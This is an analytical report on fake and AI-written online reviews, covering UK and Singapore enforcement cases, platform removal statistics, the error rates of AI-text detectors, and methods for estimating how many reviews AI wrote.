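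The CMA opened its first investigations into reviews under the new powers on 26 March 2026 and announced them the next day in a press release, *Fake and misleading reviews*. The CMA has not concluded that any of the companies broke the law.

| Company | What the CMA suspects | Whose reviews | Alleged part of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autotrader, a car sales site | It left some one-star reviews off its site and out of its star ratings | Customers | None |
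| Feefo, a review service | It moderated those one-star reviews | Customers | None |
| Dignity, a funeral company | It asked staff to write positive reviews of its crematoria | Staff | None |
| Just Eat, a food delivery platform | Its rating system inflated the stars of some restaurants and grocers | Customers | None |
| Pasta Evangelists, a pasta company | It offered undisclosed discounts on future orders for five-star reviews on delivery apps | Customers | None |

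The CMA mentioned AI once in the announcement, in its tips for shoppers, where it warned that AI can make fake reviews fluent and convincing. It advised caution with reviews that seem too slick or closely resemble one another. This advice is a weak way to tell fake reviews from genuine ones, because honest customers also use chatbots, and a person may have typed the repetitive "Lance Smith" reviews in the Premium Home Service case.

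At most one of these five investigations could have centred on AI-written fakes, so the absence of AI from all five should not be counted as five negative findings. Only in the Dignity case does the CMA suspect that somebody other than a customer wrote the reviews, and a company that can ask its employees for reviews has little need of a text generator. In the other four, the allegations concern what the company did with customers' reviews or how it obtained them. If a Pasta Evangelists customer had used ChatGPT to write a five-star review to get a discount, the allegation against the company would be the same.

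The mix of cases doesn't reflect how common each practice is, either. The CMA said it took cases at each stage in the life of a review, from how a business obtains it to how it affects a star rating. Two of the five companies are under investigation over missing one-star reviews because one moderated the other's reviews, so their share of the cases doesn't mean the practice accounts for 40% of review abuse.

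The CMA had said it expected to give an update in September 2026. On 14 October, Cochrane (2026), its executive director for consumer protection, wrote in *Direct consumer enforcement* that all five investigations were continuing and that she expected a further update "in the coming months". She announced no findings. The CMA suspects Dignity of asking staff to write reviews, and Cochrane warned businesses that this could be unlawful because commissioning a review doesn't have to involve paying a consumer.

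The CMA has moved much faster on pricing than on reviews. It opened eight pricing investigations in November 2025 and had settled seven of them by October 2026. Its fines totalled £4.7 million in the first year of the new regime and more than £11.8 million in the next six months, but none were for misleading reviews, because all five review cases were still open. Pricing cases are probably easier to prove. An investigator can see a hidden fee by going through the checkout, whereas finding out why a one-star review never appeared takes internal records and someone to explain them.

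Fines over reviews could still be large. Dignity reported turnover of £326.3 million for 2024 and Pasta Evangelists reported £33.2 million. If those figures cover each company's worldwide business, the maximum fines would be about £32.6 million and £3.3 million.

In July 2026, the CMA opened a consumer case against Microsoft over how it told subscribers about changes to Microsoft 365, including the addition of its AI assistant, Copilot. In this case, as in most of the FTC's, AI was part of what the company was selling.

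### Singapore's two findings of AI

The Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore (CCCS) acted in its first fake-review case in June 2024, against the furniture seller Loft Home Furnishing. According to Mothership's *Loft Home Furnishing caught putting fake 5-star reviews on website, gets warning* (2024), Loft and two related businesses posted the reviews on their own website between November 2022 and August 2023. The reviews carried the initials of seven real customers and photographs of the furniture in their homes. The customers did not know about the reviews until they saw them, and some complained. Mothership's account does not mention AI.

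In the second case, the business used nearly the same method, plus a chatbot. The CCCS's *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025) describes how a car-detailing business posted fake five-star reviews on a car sales site for two years, using its customers' names, registration numbers and photographs of their cars. Anyone could submit a review by scanning a QR code, without an account. The regulator began investigating in January 2025 after one customer found a fake review under her name, and seven others then confirmed that they had not written theirs either. The regulator also used software to analyse when reviews had appeared, and found large numbers of suspicious five-star reviews on certain dates.

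Faced with this evidence, the company admitted posting the reviews and using ChatGPT to tailor each one to the service the customer had bought. As in the Premium Home Service case, the evidence that the reviews were fake had nothing to do with AI. The regulator learned about ChatGPT from the company's admission, and without it would probably have recorded the case as one of ordinary fake reviews.

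The company, however, said publicly that employees had written the reviews "without proper disclosure", according to The Business Times' *CCCS takes action against car groomer Lambency Detailing*. Both accounts can be true, since an employee presumably typed the details into ChatGPT and posted the output. But a researcher would class the reviews as staff-written based on the company's statement and as AI-written based on the regulator's. The American cases are uncertain in the same way, since TruHeight's employees may also have used a chatbot.

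In September 2026 the regulator announced a much bigger case. AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) reports that the director of a marketing firm allegedly supplied about 100 businesses with fake reviews, using AI-generated text, reviewers recruited and paid through Telegram, and a dashboard where clients could manage their ratings. CNA's *Around 100 businesses caught buying fake reviews in largest probe* (2026) adds that 45 businesses admitted buying reviews in the first phase of the investigation. Those businesses must apologise publicly and commit to removing the reviews.

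Pursuing the supplier exposed buyers that complaints might never have revealed. The FTC could have used Rytr's logs in a similar way, but it has announced no case against any subscriber. The Singapore case also shows how much a count depends on its unit. An analyst could record it as one case, 45 admitted buyers or about 100 suspected buyers, so the "number of AI review cases" in a small country could vary about a hundredfold.

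The day before the announcement, the broadcaster CNA published *Sold for S$5 per post* (2026), an investigation that found six businesses using two other suppliers of fake reviews. The buyers included a law firm, a funeral home and a private investigator.

AI appears more often in Singapore's record than in Britain's, partly because the two regulators have pursued different conduct. The Singapore cases all involve people who made up reviews, a task for which a text generator is useful. Another reason is that the car detailer confessed. Three cases are too few to show what share of Singapore's fake reviews involve AI, but they show that small businesses with no technical skill were using it by 2025.

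### Why ordinary cheating often doesn't need AI

Most of the conduct in these records relies on people a business already has access to, such as employees it can ask for reviews or customers it can reward for them. Sellers without enough employees or customers can recruit strangers. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the campaign group Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers who use Facebook to find reviewers for Amazon and Google Maps and pay them in free products or commissions. Specialised websites organise the same trade on a larger scale, using individuals or bots to post the reviews.

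AI replaces only a cheap part of this work. On Rytr's $9 plan, a 300-character review cost roughly three US cents, which would be less than 1% of the Singapore price of S$5 (around US$4) per post. Most of that price must cover the account, the posting and the supplier's profit. This fits the allegation that the Singapore supplier used AI to write the reviews and paid people to post them. It also suggests that the main effect of AI in such schemes is to replace human labour in misuse that would have happened anyway.

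The car detailer is a partial exception. The review site didn't require an account, so the company needed only text and customer details, and it already had the details. Chatbots are likely to add the most new misuse on sites like this, where writing is the main obstacle to posting many fake reviews. The site's owner responded by considering confirmation by text message or email, which would make fake reviews harder to post but no harder to write.

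Hiding bad reviews requires no writing, and it can distort a rating more than a large batch of fakes. A hypothetical page with 100 honest reviews, 80 five-star and 20 one-star, averages 4.2. If the publisher hides ten of the one-star reviews, the average rises to about 4.56. A seller would have to post 80 fake five-star reviews to get the same result. Those fakes might trip a platform's filters, and some would end up in a removal count. The hidden reviews would never be counted as fakes, and a researcher who sampled the page would correctly conclude that every review on it was genuine.

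## How many fake reviews do platforms remove, and how many involve AI?

Review platforms act far more often than regulators do. In 2025, Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews, and Google blocked or removed 292 million Maps reviews that broke its policies. Of the five large platforms compared below, only Tripadvisor and Yelp give a figure for AI-written reviews. Tripadvisor counted 214,000 in 2024, and Yelp counted nearly 500,000 in 2025. Both sites reject AI-written reviews even when a real customer posted them, so these figures are not counts of AI-written fakes.

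### How a platform arrives at its count

According to Trustpilot's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), customers can submit a review unprompted or after an invitation from the business. The review must reflect a genuine experience, but the customer need not have bought anything. Software scans the text for breaches of the site's policies, looks for warning signs such as a suspicious location, and compares the review with hundreds of thousands of others from recent weeks and months to find patterns. Moderators handle reviews that users and businesses flag, and a separate team of investigators joins groups that trade in fake reviews to learn their methods.

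A new tool has cut the time moderators spend on each review from seven minutes to under ten seconds. In that time a moderator can probably do little more than accept or reject the software's suggestion, so "human" removals may depend on software more than the word implies.

Amazon sorts reviews in a similar way. Most go up immediately, the software blocks those it rates as clearly fake, and investigators examine the doubtful ones. In 2024, Tripadvisor's software passed 87.8% of reviews, rejected 7.3% and sent 4.9% to moderators, according to 10 Minutes News for Hoteliers (2025). Of the fakes Tripadvisor identified in 2022, it blocked 72% before publication, according to Travel Tomorrow's *Tripadvisor transparency report reveals 4.4% of reviews are fake*, so travellers could have read the other 28%.

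Removal counts mostly reflect what software rejected, because user reports add little to the totals. In 2020, Google removed 960,000 Maps reviews that users had reported, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Maps Spam Efforts Lead To Removal Of 55M Reviews* (2021). That was under 2% of the 55 million it blocked or removed that year. Yelp removed about 193,700 reported reviews in the United States in 2025, and only a quarter of those failed to reflect first-hand experience.

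The company then decides what to publish. Trustpilot counts "fake reviews", Google counts "policy-violating" ones and Amazon counts "suspected" fakes. Even a single company can use its category loosely. In its annual report, Trustpilot calls the 7.8 million reviews fake, but its chief executive attributes the same removals to better detection of content that does not fit the site's guidelines, which is a broader group. In 2025 Trustpilot's internal auditors reviewed the non-financial figures it publishes and recommended stronger definitions and documentation.

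Publication dates vary too. Trustpilot released its 2025 total in March 2026 and repeated it on 24 November in its Trust Report, which it had expected to publish in the first half of the year. News coverage in November therefore reported a figure first published eight months earlier.

### The latest figures

| Platform and year | Reviews submitted | Removed or blocked | Share of submissions | Part played by software | Figure for AI-written reviews |
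|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot, 2025 | 70.1 million | 7.8 million fakes | 11% | 91% of removals | None |
| Tripadvisor, 2024 | 31.1 million | 2.7 million fakes | 8% to 9% | Rejected 7.3% of all submissions | 214,000 removed |
| Google Maps, 2025 | About 1.3 billion | 292 million policy-violating reviews | About 23% | No share given | None in its summary of the year |
| Amazon, 2025 | Not published | "Hundreds of millions" of suspected fakes | Cannot be calculated | Blocks before publication; no share given | None in its summary of the year |
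| Yelp, 2025 | About 22 million | About 2.4 million | 11% | No share given | Nearly 500,000 suspected and filtered out |

The 91% in Trustpilot's row is the share of removals made by software, not the share of all fakes that software caught. If another 8 million fakes had gone undetected in 2025, the software would have caught about 7.1 million out of 15.8 million, or 45%.

Samantaray wrote that Google blocked or removed the 292 million reviews "while publishing more than 1 billion helpful reviews". The billion includes only published reviews, so the share blocked or removed is roughly 292 million out of 1.29 billion, or 23%. This is not the share of reviews that were fake, since reviews can also break Google's policies by being abusive or off topic.

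Tripadvisor's rate has a smaller version of the same problem. Its 2.7 million fake reviews are 8.7% of 31.1 million, but NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024* puts the rate at around 8%. Someone may have rounded down, or the 31.1 million may exclude the fakes, which would make the rate 2.7 million out of 33.8 million, or 8.0%.

Amazon's figures have become less precise. It blocked more than 200 million suspected fake reviews in 2022, more than 250 million in 2023, according to Amazon (2024), and more than 275 million in 2024. For 2025, it gives only "hundreds of millions", which could be higher or lower than the 2024 total. Amazon also doesn't publish how many reviews are submitted each year, so readers can't calculate what share it blocks.

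### Why Trustpilot's count more than tripled

Trustpilot removed 2.2 million fake reviews in 2020, according to its first transparency report. It removed 3.3 million in 2023, 4.5 million in 2024 and 7.8 million in 2025. Removals grew by an average of 14% a year up to 2023, then by 36%, then by 73%. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the faster growth could be due to a surge in chatbot-written fakes, but Trustpilot may also have got better at finding them.

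The removal rate implied by these counts depends on whether the total includes the removed reviews. In 2025, the number of active reviews on the site rose from 301 million to 361 million, an increase of 60 million. The site should have gained about 62 million reviews if the 70.1 million submissions included the removed fakes, or about 70 million if they did not. Reviews that authors deleted, or that Trustpilot took down for other reasons, could explain the 2 million difference between the lower estimate and the actual increase. So the total includes removed reviews, and the removal rate was 11.1%.

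For 2024, 9colonne's *Trustpilot AI powered software scores major win against fake reviews* gives a rate of 7.4%, or 4.5 million of 61 million reviews "posted". "Posted" could mean only the reviews that went live, but the 61 million was almost certainly counted the same way as the 70.1 million for 2025. Trustpilot reports that new review volume grew by 15% in 2025, which matches the increase between the two totals.

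If Trustpilot had removed 7.4% of submissions again in 2025, it would have taken down about 5.2 million reviews. Growth in submissions therefore explains about 0.7 million of the 3.3 million increase in removals, or a fifth. The rest came from the rise in the share of reviews removed.

Trustpilot's published data isn't enough to explain that rise. The removal rate is roughly the share of submissions that are fake multiplied by the share of fakes that the site catches, and Trustpilot publishes neither. The two hypothetical histories below would both produce its removal rates, assuming for simplicity that it never removed a genuine review.

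| History | Fakes among submissions, 2024 to 2025 | Fakes caught, 2024 to 2025 | Fakes among published reviews, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better detection | 15% to 15% | 49% to 74% | 8% to 4% |
| More fakes | 10% to 15% | 74% to 74% | 3% to 4% |

Trustpilot's removal count for 2025 would be the same whether detection improved or fakes increased. Shoppers would have seen half as many fakes as the year before in the first case and more in the second.

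There is evidence of both better detection and more fake reviews. Trustpilot replaced all its fraud-detection models in 2025, and one of the new ones picks up five times as many businesses submitting fakes. In its *Results for the year ended 31 December 2025* (2026), Trustpilot also told investors that it, like the rest of the industry, was "seeing increased fake review volume", but it gave no estimate of the increase. Policy may have shifted as well, since Trustpilot checked its practices against the CMA's new guidance that year and made changes where it found gaps.

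TechInformed reported that automatic removals rose 53% in 2024, and software made 90% of that year's removals, so software's share of removals in 2023 can also be calculated.

| Year | All removals | By software | By other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.3 million | About 2.65 million | About 0.65 million |
| 2024 | 4.5 million | About 4.05 million | About 0.45 million |
| 2025 | 7.8 million | About 7.1 million | About 0.7 million |

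Almost all the growth since 2023 came from software. The last column shrank in 2024 but grew by about half in 2025, much faster than the number of reviews. Better software alone should have kept it shrinking, by leaving fewer fakes for users and staff to find. The growth is only weak evidence that fakes increased, because the ten-second moderation tool also let staff get through more cases. Probably the software improved and fakes also increased, but how much each contributed is unknown.

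A single cause is clearer in Google's count of removed reviews, which fell from about 75 million to 55 million in 2020. Google's *A look at how we tackle fake and fraudulent contributed content* attributes the fall to people going out less in the pandemic and writing fewer reviews, so the count could have fallen without any change in fraudsters' behavior.

PhocusWire reports that Tripadvisor removed 2.7 million fake reviews in 2024, up from 2 million in 2023, while attempts to post fakes fell by 34%. The figures for removals and attempts may use different units, and some of the removed reviews may have been old ones. Tripadvisor credited the rise in removals to a stricter policy and stronger detection, and at least by its measure, cheating declined.

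The jump in Yelp's review removals probably came mostly from a different kind of scam, in which people posed as airline phone support. Yelp removed 4% of submitted reviews in 2023, 3% in 2024 and 11% in 2025, and the total rose from about 0.6 million in 2024 to about 2.4 million in 2025. It also closed 1.3 million accounts in 2025, more than double the 2024 number, mainly because of these scammers. When Yelp closes an account for deception, it removes that account's reviews too, but it doesn't say how many the phone scammers had posted. Few people would think of phone scams when they read that fake reviews on Yelp have quadrupled.

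Google's total rose by 22% in 2025, the year it promised the CMA better screening.

### Who counts AI-written reviews

Yelp forbids reviewers to use outside AI tools to write their reviews, so even an honest diner breaks its rules if she asks a chatbot to tidy up her complaints. Tripadvisor also removes reviews it identifies as AI-written. Its head of trust and safety, Becky Foley, told PhocusWire that the company wants to spare travellers a "sea of sameness", a reason that has little to do with fraud.

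Trustpilot judges reviews by whether they reflect a genuine experience. Its vice-president of technology, Grant Smith, said that AI doesn't make fake reviews harder to prevent because the text is "just a small part" of what the company examines. Google and Amazon say they screen for policy breaches and suspicious behaviour, and neither describes a separate category for AI. The general totals for all three sites include any AI-written fakes they catch.

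A platform's policy on AI-written text can affect its published AI removal count more than the reviews themselves do. Suppose two sites with perfect detection each receive a million reviews, of which 30,000 are AI-written and 10,000 of those are also fake. The site that bans AI-written text reports 30,000 removals for AI. The site that bans only fakes removes those 10,000 AI-written fakes but publishes no AI figure. A journalist comparing the two would conclude that AI is a problem on only one of them.

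Tripadvisor's 214,000 is 0.7% of the reviews it received in 2024, and Yelp's 500,000 is 2.3% of those it received in 2025. These figures are not evidence of a rising trend, because the sites attract different reviewers and use different software, and Yelp introduced several new ways of detecting AI text in 2025.

The true number of AI-written fakes could be lower or higher than either platform's figure. Some of the removed reviews were honest, and others were not AI-written. Yelp calls its half million "suspected", and at its volume, a 1% error rate on human-written reviews would mean about 200,000 wrongly flagged. The figures also miss AI-written fakes that the software doesn't flag, and those removed because of the account that posted them before anyone checks the writing. Tripadvisor's published totals don't show how many of the 214,000 reviews it removed as AI-written are among its 2.7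 million fakes, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that 8% of fakes are AI-written.

Tripadvisor's breakdown of fake reviews by who was behind them fits the pattern in regulators' cases. Of the fakes, 54% were "review boosting", in which owners or staff praised their own business, and only 2.1% were paid reviews. Tripadvisor (2025) linked 360,000 removed reviews to schemes that reward employees for positive reviews, more than it removed for being AI-written.

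In November 2026, Trustpilot warned that "bad actors" were using AI to scale up their deception, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). This is consistent with Smith's confidence, because AI could increase the number of attempts without making each one harder to catch. But Trustpilot sells trust in reviews and has a commercial interest in the idea that AI makes such trust scarce. Outsiders can't check its warning without a count of AI-written fakes.

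### Testing the filters from outside

An outsider can test a platform's filters by posting fake reviews and seeing which get through. *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* (Walsh) describes how Which? did this. The article is undated, but it mentions June's figures and an incoming prime minister who had yet to introduce the consumer bill, which places it in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release.

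Which? invented a business called Gold Lion Labs and signed up with a review broker found through a Google search. Brokers were charging as little as £4 a review. Eleven five-star reviews appeared on Facebook in one day, and nineteen appeared on Google within a week. After three weeks, the business had nineteen five-star reviews on Trustpilot and a score of 4.6, compared with an average of 3.6 for its category. Two reviewers gave it five stars but posted the same French text, which said that the company and its reviews were fake.

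The investigators found that the nineteen Facebook profiles that praised Gold Lion Labs had also reviewed 168 other businesses, and that all nineteen had given five stars to the same Mexican restaurant in Oregon. On Trustpilot, one of the reviewers had praised a business that scored 4.9 from 974 reviews, and 91% of its five-star ratings came from people who had never reviewed anything else. That share is suspiciously high. Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) reports that more than 23 million people wrote their first Trustpilot review in 2025, so first reviews made up only about a third of that year's submissions.

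Meta, which owns Facebook, said it was investigating and had put extensive time and resources into the problem. It removed 18 of the 29 profiles that Which? reported but took more than a month to remove the rest, and Gold Lion Labs was still on the site when Which? published. Google said it monitors for fraudulent content around the clock and acts swiftly. It had given a similar assurance the year before, after Which? bought Google reviews in another test. Trustpilot restricted two of the businesses and sent the broker a cease-and-desist letter, after which the broker stopped selling Trustpilot reviews. More than a thousand reviews were removed across the platforms as a result of the investigation.

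The test shows that a beginner with a small budget could get past all three filters in 2022. It doesn't show how often fakes got past, because Which? didn't report how many reviews the broker tried to post. Nineteen surviving reviews would mean a 100% success rate if the broker had submitted 19, but 10% if it had submitted 190. Repeating the test each year with the same method, and recording how many reviews were submitted and how many survived, would let us estimate the share of fakes caught. We need that estimate to choose between the two invented Trustpilot histories. The 2022 result is a poor guide to how a £4 review would fare now, because all three companies have since changed their systems and brokers now have chatbots.

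An earlier Which? investigation looked for suspicious patterns in Tripadvisor's existing reviews. Which?'s *Fake TripAdvisor reviews push world's best hotels up the rankings* (2019) reports that the site removed 730 five-star reviews of what was then Jordan's top-ranked hotel shortly after Which? asked about them. Tripadvisor still called the analysis "flawed" and too reliant on assumptions. The objection has some merit, since outsiders can't see the account data that the company's investigators use. But the removals suggest that Which? had found at least some real problems.

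Regulators also have doubts about the filters. Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million in March 2026 after examining whether reviews on the site were authentic and representative. The company disputes the findings and said it would appeal.

Outsiders can also measure how many reviews disappear after publication. Rijo (2026), in *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days*, reports a study of 2.7 million Google Maps reviews in which 1.95% were gone within a week. At that rate, about 20 million of the roughly one billion reviews that Google published in 2025 would have disappeared in their first week, equal to 7% of the 292 million that Google says it blocked or removed. The businesses in the study may not be typical, and some reviewers delete their own posts. Still, this small share is consistent with Google's statement in *New ways AI helps keep business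 information trustworthy* that in 2024 it removed the vast majority of offending reviews before anyone saw them. It also means that outsiders can check only a small fraction of Google's total.

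## How many published reviews are fake or written by AI?

Removal counts leave out fakes that platforms missed, so estimates of what shoppers read come from samples of published reviews. Recent samples suggest that AI wrote about 1% to 4% of the most prominent reviews of Amazon best-sellers, and 21% to 30% of reviews of agents on the American property site Zillow in 2025. The share of reviews that are fake is less certain. The main estimates range from 11% to 15%, but the best-documented one relies mostly on reviews written before ChatGPT existed.

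### How a detector produces a percentage

*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that neither people nor language models could tell AI-written product reviews from real Amazon ones. Specialised detectors do better. Most are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing. A detector gives each text a score and flags it as AI-written if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human text.

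The flagged share is therefore not the share that AI wrote. It includes human-written reviews flagged by mistake and leaves out AI-written reviews that the detector missed. Suppose p is the true AI-written share, D is the detection rate (the share of AI-written reviews that the detector flags) and F is the false-positive rate (the share of human-written reviews that it flags). Then:

flagged share = p × D + (1 − p) × F

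Rearranging gives the correction:

p = (flagged share − F) / (D − F)

A detector that catches 90% of AI-written reviews might flag 5% of the reviews on a site. If it also wrongly flags 1% of human-written reviews, AI wrote about 4.5% of the site's reviews ((5 − 1) / (90 − 1)). If it wrongly flags 4%, AI wrote only about 1.2% ((5 − 4) / (90 − 4)). The false-positive rate changes the estimate proportionally much less when AI text is common. If the detector flags 30% of reviews, the same two rates give about 32.6% and 30.2%.

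*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) independently measured these errors for three commercial detectors. The researchers collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, including 200 Amazon reviews, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. They also ran the AI texts through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites AI text to evade detectors. These are their results for Amazon reviews.

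| Detector | Human reviews wrongly flagged | Human reviews under 50 words wrongly flagged | AI reviews missed | GPT-4.1 reviews missed after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0% to 0.5% | 2.5% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 3.0% | 0.5% to 5% | 68% |
| Originality.ai | 1.7% | Not measured; it rejected some short texts | 0% to 1.6% | 9% |

With only 200 human reviews, a rate of 0.5% is about one mistake. Jabarian and Imas also picked each detector's threshold using the same texts they tested it on, which makes the detectors look somewhat better than they would in practice.

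The research group Epoch AI tested the versions of three AI-text detectors on sale in June 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three caught nearly all AI text that came from a simple prompt, but missed 10% to 18% when the model had imitated a particular author's style. Those passages were about 500 words long. The average Trustpilot review has 33 words, according to *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026), so a detector has far less text to analyze.

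### What the samples show

Most of the published samples come from companies that sell detectors and benefit if people worry about AI text. *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, 2025) reports that Pangram flagged 909 of 30,000 front-page reviews of 500 best-selling products. Originality.ai has audited many sites, often going back to years before ChatGPT. Almost everything the detector flagged from those years must have been a mistake, so the share flagged is an estimate of the false-positive rate on that site's reviews.

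The table shows each result corrected with the formula above. Detection rates range from 100% down to 70% to allow for disguised AI text. Spero gives no early share for Amazon, so the false-positive rate there ranges from 0% to 1.9%, the rate Jabarian and Imas found for Pangram on short reviews.

| Sample | Flagged before ChatGPT | Flagged in latest year | Corrected AI-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
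| Amazon, front-page reviews of 500 best-sellers | Not given | 3.0% (2025) | 1% to 4% |
| Home Depot and Lowe's on Trustpilot, 50 words or more | 1.4% (2018) | 4.6% (2025) | 3% to 5% |
| Airbnb | About 3% (2020) | Just over 10% (2024) | 7% to 10% |
| Google reviews | About 5% (2019) | 19% (2024) | 15% to 22% |
| Zillow agents | 3.6% (2019) | 23.7% (2025) | 21% to 30% |

The Zillow figures come from Lambert's *Fake AI Zillow Reviews Increased by 558% from 2019 to 2025*, a study of 10,000 reviews. Lambert is Originality.ai's director of marketing and sales. Two of the company's press releases, *Fake AI Airbnb Reviews Increased By 209% From 2020 to 2024* (2025) and a January 2025 release on Google reviews, each give the latest share and its growth, from which the early share can be calculated.

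Those growth rates are of little use because they compare the reviews flagged today with a baseline of false positives. *AI Content in Amazon Reviews*, also from Originality.ai, reports a 400% increase since ChatGPT's release. That would mean the detector flags 5% of reviews today if it wrongly flagged 1% before the release, and 15% if it wrongly flagged 3%.

Originality.ai also publishes reassuring results. In *Good News*, Lambert says the figures for Home Depot and Lowe's are in line with false-positive rates, which is too modest. The detector flagged under 2% of the same retailers' reviews every year from 2018 to 2022, so most of the increase to 4.6% should be real unless the company switched detectors or customers began to write very differently. (Lambert also calls it a 400% rise, but it is about 240%.) Another of the company's releases, also headed *Good News*, gives the same explanation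 for a 4.4% share among 11,263 health and wellness reviews. That explanation could be right, since the release gives no earlier figure for comparison.

The Trustpilot sample leaves out reviews shorter than 50 words, which must be a large part of the site because its average review is 33 words long. If people who write short reviews rarely use a chatbot, the AI-written share across all reviews would be lower than 3% to 5%.

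Reviews of professionals seem to contain the most AI text. This may be because clients thanking an estate agent or a lawyer try to write something longer and more careful than people reviewing batteries do, or because the professionals draft the reviews themselves. Law360's *'Here Is The Revised Review': AI Is Flooding Law Firm Ratings* reports that Originality.ai flagged 58.3% of reviews of Boston law offices, but Boston had the highest share of any city in that study.

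A much larger sample points to a lower share. According to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*, the Transparency Company, which uses software to detect fake reviews, examined 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services in late 2024. It was highly confident that AI wrote all or part of 2.3 million of them, or 3.2%. Both results can be right, because the company counted only the clearest cases and its sample may include years of reviews from before chatbots. For professional services, the evidence therefore supports a share anywhere from 3% to about 30%.

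Shopping sites vary nearly as much. Lambert mentions that Originality.ai flagged 8.7% of reviews on Daraz and 22.9% on Snapdeal, two Asian marketplaces, in 2024. Amazon's 1% to 4% covers only front-page reviews of best-sellers. These are the reviews most shoppers see, but a best-seller with thousands of genuine reviews has less to gain from a few generated ones than a new product with no reviews.

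### Estimating the share without judging any single review

There is another way to estimate how much of a body of text AI wrote, and it works even when nobody can say which items are AI-written. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, start with texts from before ChatGPT and have a language model write similar ones. They measure how often words occur in each set, then look for the blend of the two patterns that best matches recent texts. If P(x) is the probability of sentence x under the human pattern and Q(x) its probability under the AI pattern, the estimated AI share is the value of α that maximises the sum, over all sentences, of

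log[(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)]

To see why this works, suppose, with made-up numbers, that "seamless" appears in 1% of human sentences, 11% of AI sentences and 3% of this year's sentences. AI must then have written about (3 − 1) / (11 − 1), or 20%, of this year's sentences. This is the detector correction again, with one word as a very poor detector. "Seamless" would be useless for accusing anyone, because plenty of people use it, but the errors largely cancel out over many words and hundreds of thousands of sentences.

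Liang and colleagues tested the method on complaints written before ChatGPT, mixed with AI-written ones in known proportions. The estimates were consistently about two percentage points too high, at 1.8% when none of the text was AI-written and 17.1% when the true share was 15%.

They then applied the method to 687,241 complaints about banks and lenders that consumers sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency. The estimated AI share rose from 1.5% before ChatGPT to 15.3% by August 2023, but had reached only 17.7% a year later, or about 16% after allowing for the two-point error. Liang and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound because the method can miss heavily edited AI text. They also found AI text in up to 24% of corporate press releases and 14% of United Nations press releases.

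None of these texts are reviews, but the complaints come from consumers describing what a company did to them, and few of those people would have had a commercial reason to invent a dispute with their bank. If about one in six used AI, many honest reviewers probably do too. The share among reviewers could be much lower, since a complaint to a federal agency is harder to write than a short product review.

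The method would suit reviews well because it works on short texts, and researchers could run it separately on five-star and one-star reviews, or on verified and unverified ones. They would have to recreate the AI pattern with current models, because the words that models overuse change. When Liang and colleagues used a newer model to build that pattern for press releases, their estimates rose slightly.

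### How many reviews are fake, whoever wrote them

Alma Economics' *Fake Online Reviews Research* (2023), commissioned by the British government just as chatbots were becoming popular, estimated that 11% to 15% of reviews in three common product categories were fake. The consultancy trained a model on about 4,200 Amazon products, roughly 1,500 of which had sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups in 2019 and 2020. The most useful clues were about who had written the reviews, because paid reviewers form a small pool and products with paid reviews tend to share reviewers.

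Alma Economics then ran the model on about 1.8 million Amazon reviews, the latest from October 2018. It classed 11.1% of home and kitchen reviews, 11.5% of sports and outdoors reviews and 12.9% of electronics reviews as fake. These categories showed no clear common trend over time. The upper figure of 15% comes from adding eight smaller sites, where the model classed 33% to 46% of reviews as fake. Alma Economics warned that those results were much less reliable, because few people on the smaller sites review several products.

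The Amazon estimate has problems too. The training data identified products whose sellers bought reviews, but such products can also have many genuine reviews, and counting those as fake would inflate the total. The model also classified over 99.9% of the test reviews correctly, which is implausibly good, while simpler models classified about 83% correctly. Its features described whole products, so if reviews of the same product were in both the training and the test data, the model could have classified them by recognising the product.

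The same correction for detector error applies here. If the model caught 90% of fakes but wrongly flagged 5% of genuine reviews, its 11.1% estimate would fall to 7.2%. The true share of fake reviews on Amazon before 2019 could easily have been anywhere from 5% to 13%.

The Transparency Company estimated in 2024 that nearly 14% of reviews of home, legal and medical services were fake. The British figure is similar, but the two estimates cover different kinds of business and use different methods, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

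### An AI-written review can be honest

Companies that sell AI detectors often treat "AI-written" as meaning "fake". An Originality.ai press release is headlined *31.5% of Holiday Shopping Reviews Are Likely Fake, New Study Reveals* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2024), but its text describes those reviews as likely AI-generated. Spero writes that posting AI-generated reviews is illegal in the United States, but this is true only of fake ones. ABC News reports that Amazon and Trustpilot accept AI-assisted reviews of genuine experiences. Even Yelp, which forbids outside AI tools, gives reviewers its own AI guidance as they write. *AI in the Pen* (Wang, Liang and Wei, 2025) studies this guidance.

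A review can therefore fall into any of four groups.

| Group | Example | What is known about its share |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written and honest | A diner types a complaint about her own meal | Only what remains after subtracting the other three |
| Human-written and fake | A law firm pays staff to obtain reviews from friends who were never clients | Alma Economics: 11% to 13% of Amazon reviews up to 2018, probably an overestimate |
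| AI-written and honest | A customer asks a chatbot to tidy up her account of a real purchase | No direct measurement |
| AI-written and fake | Singapore's car detailer generates praise under its customers' names | No direct measurement; cannot exceed the AI-written share |

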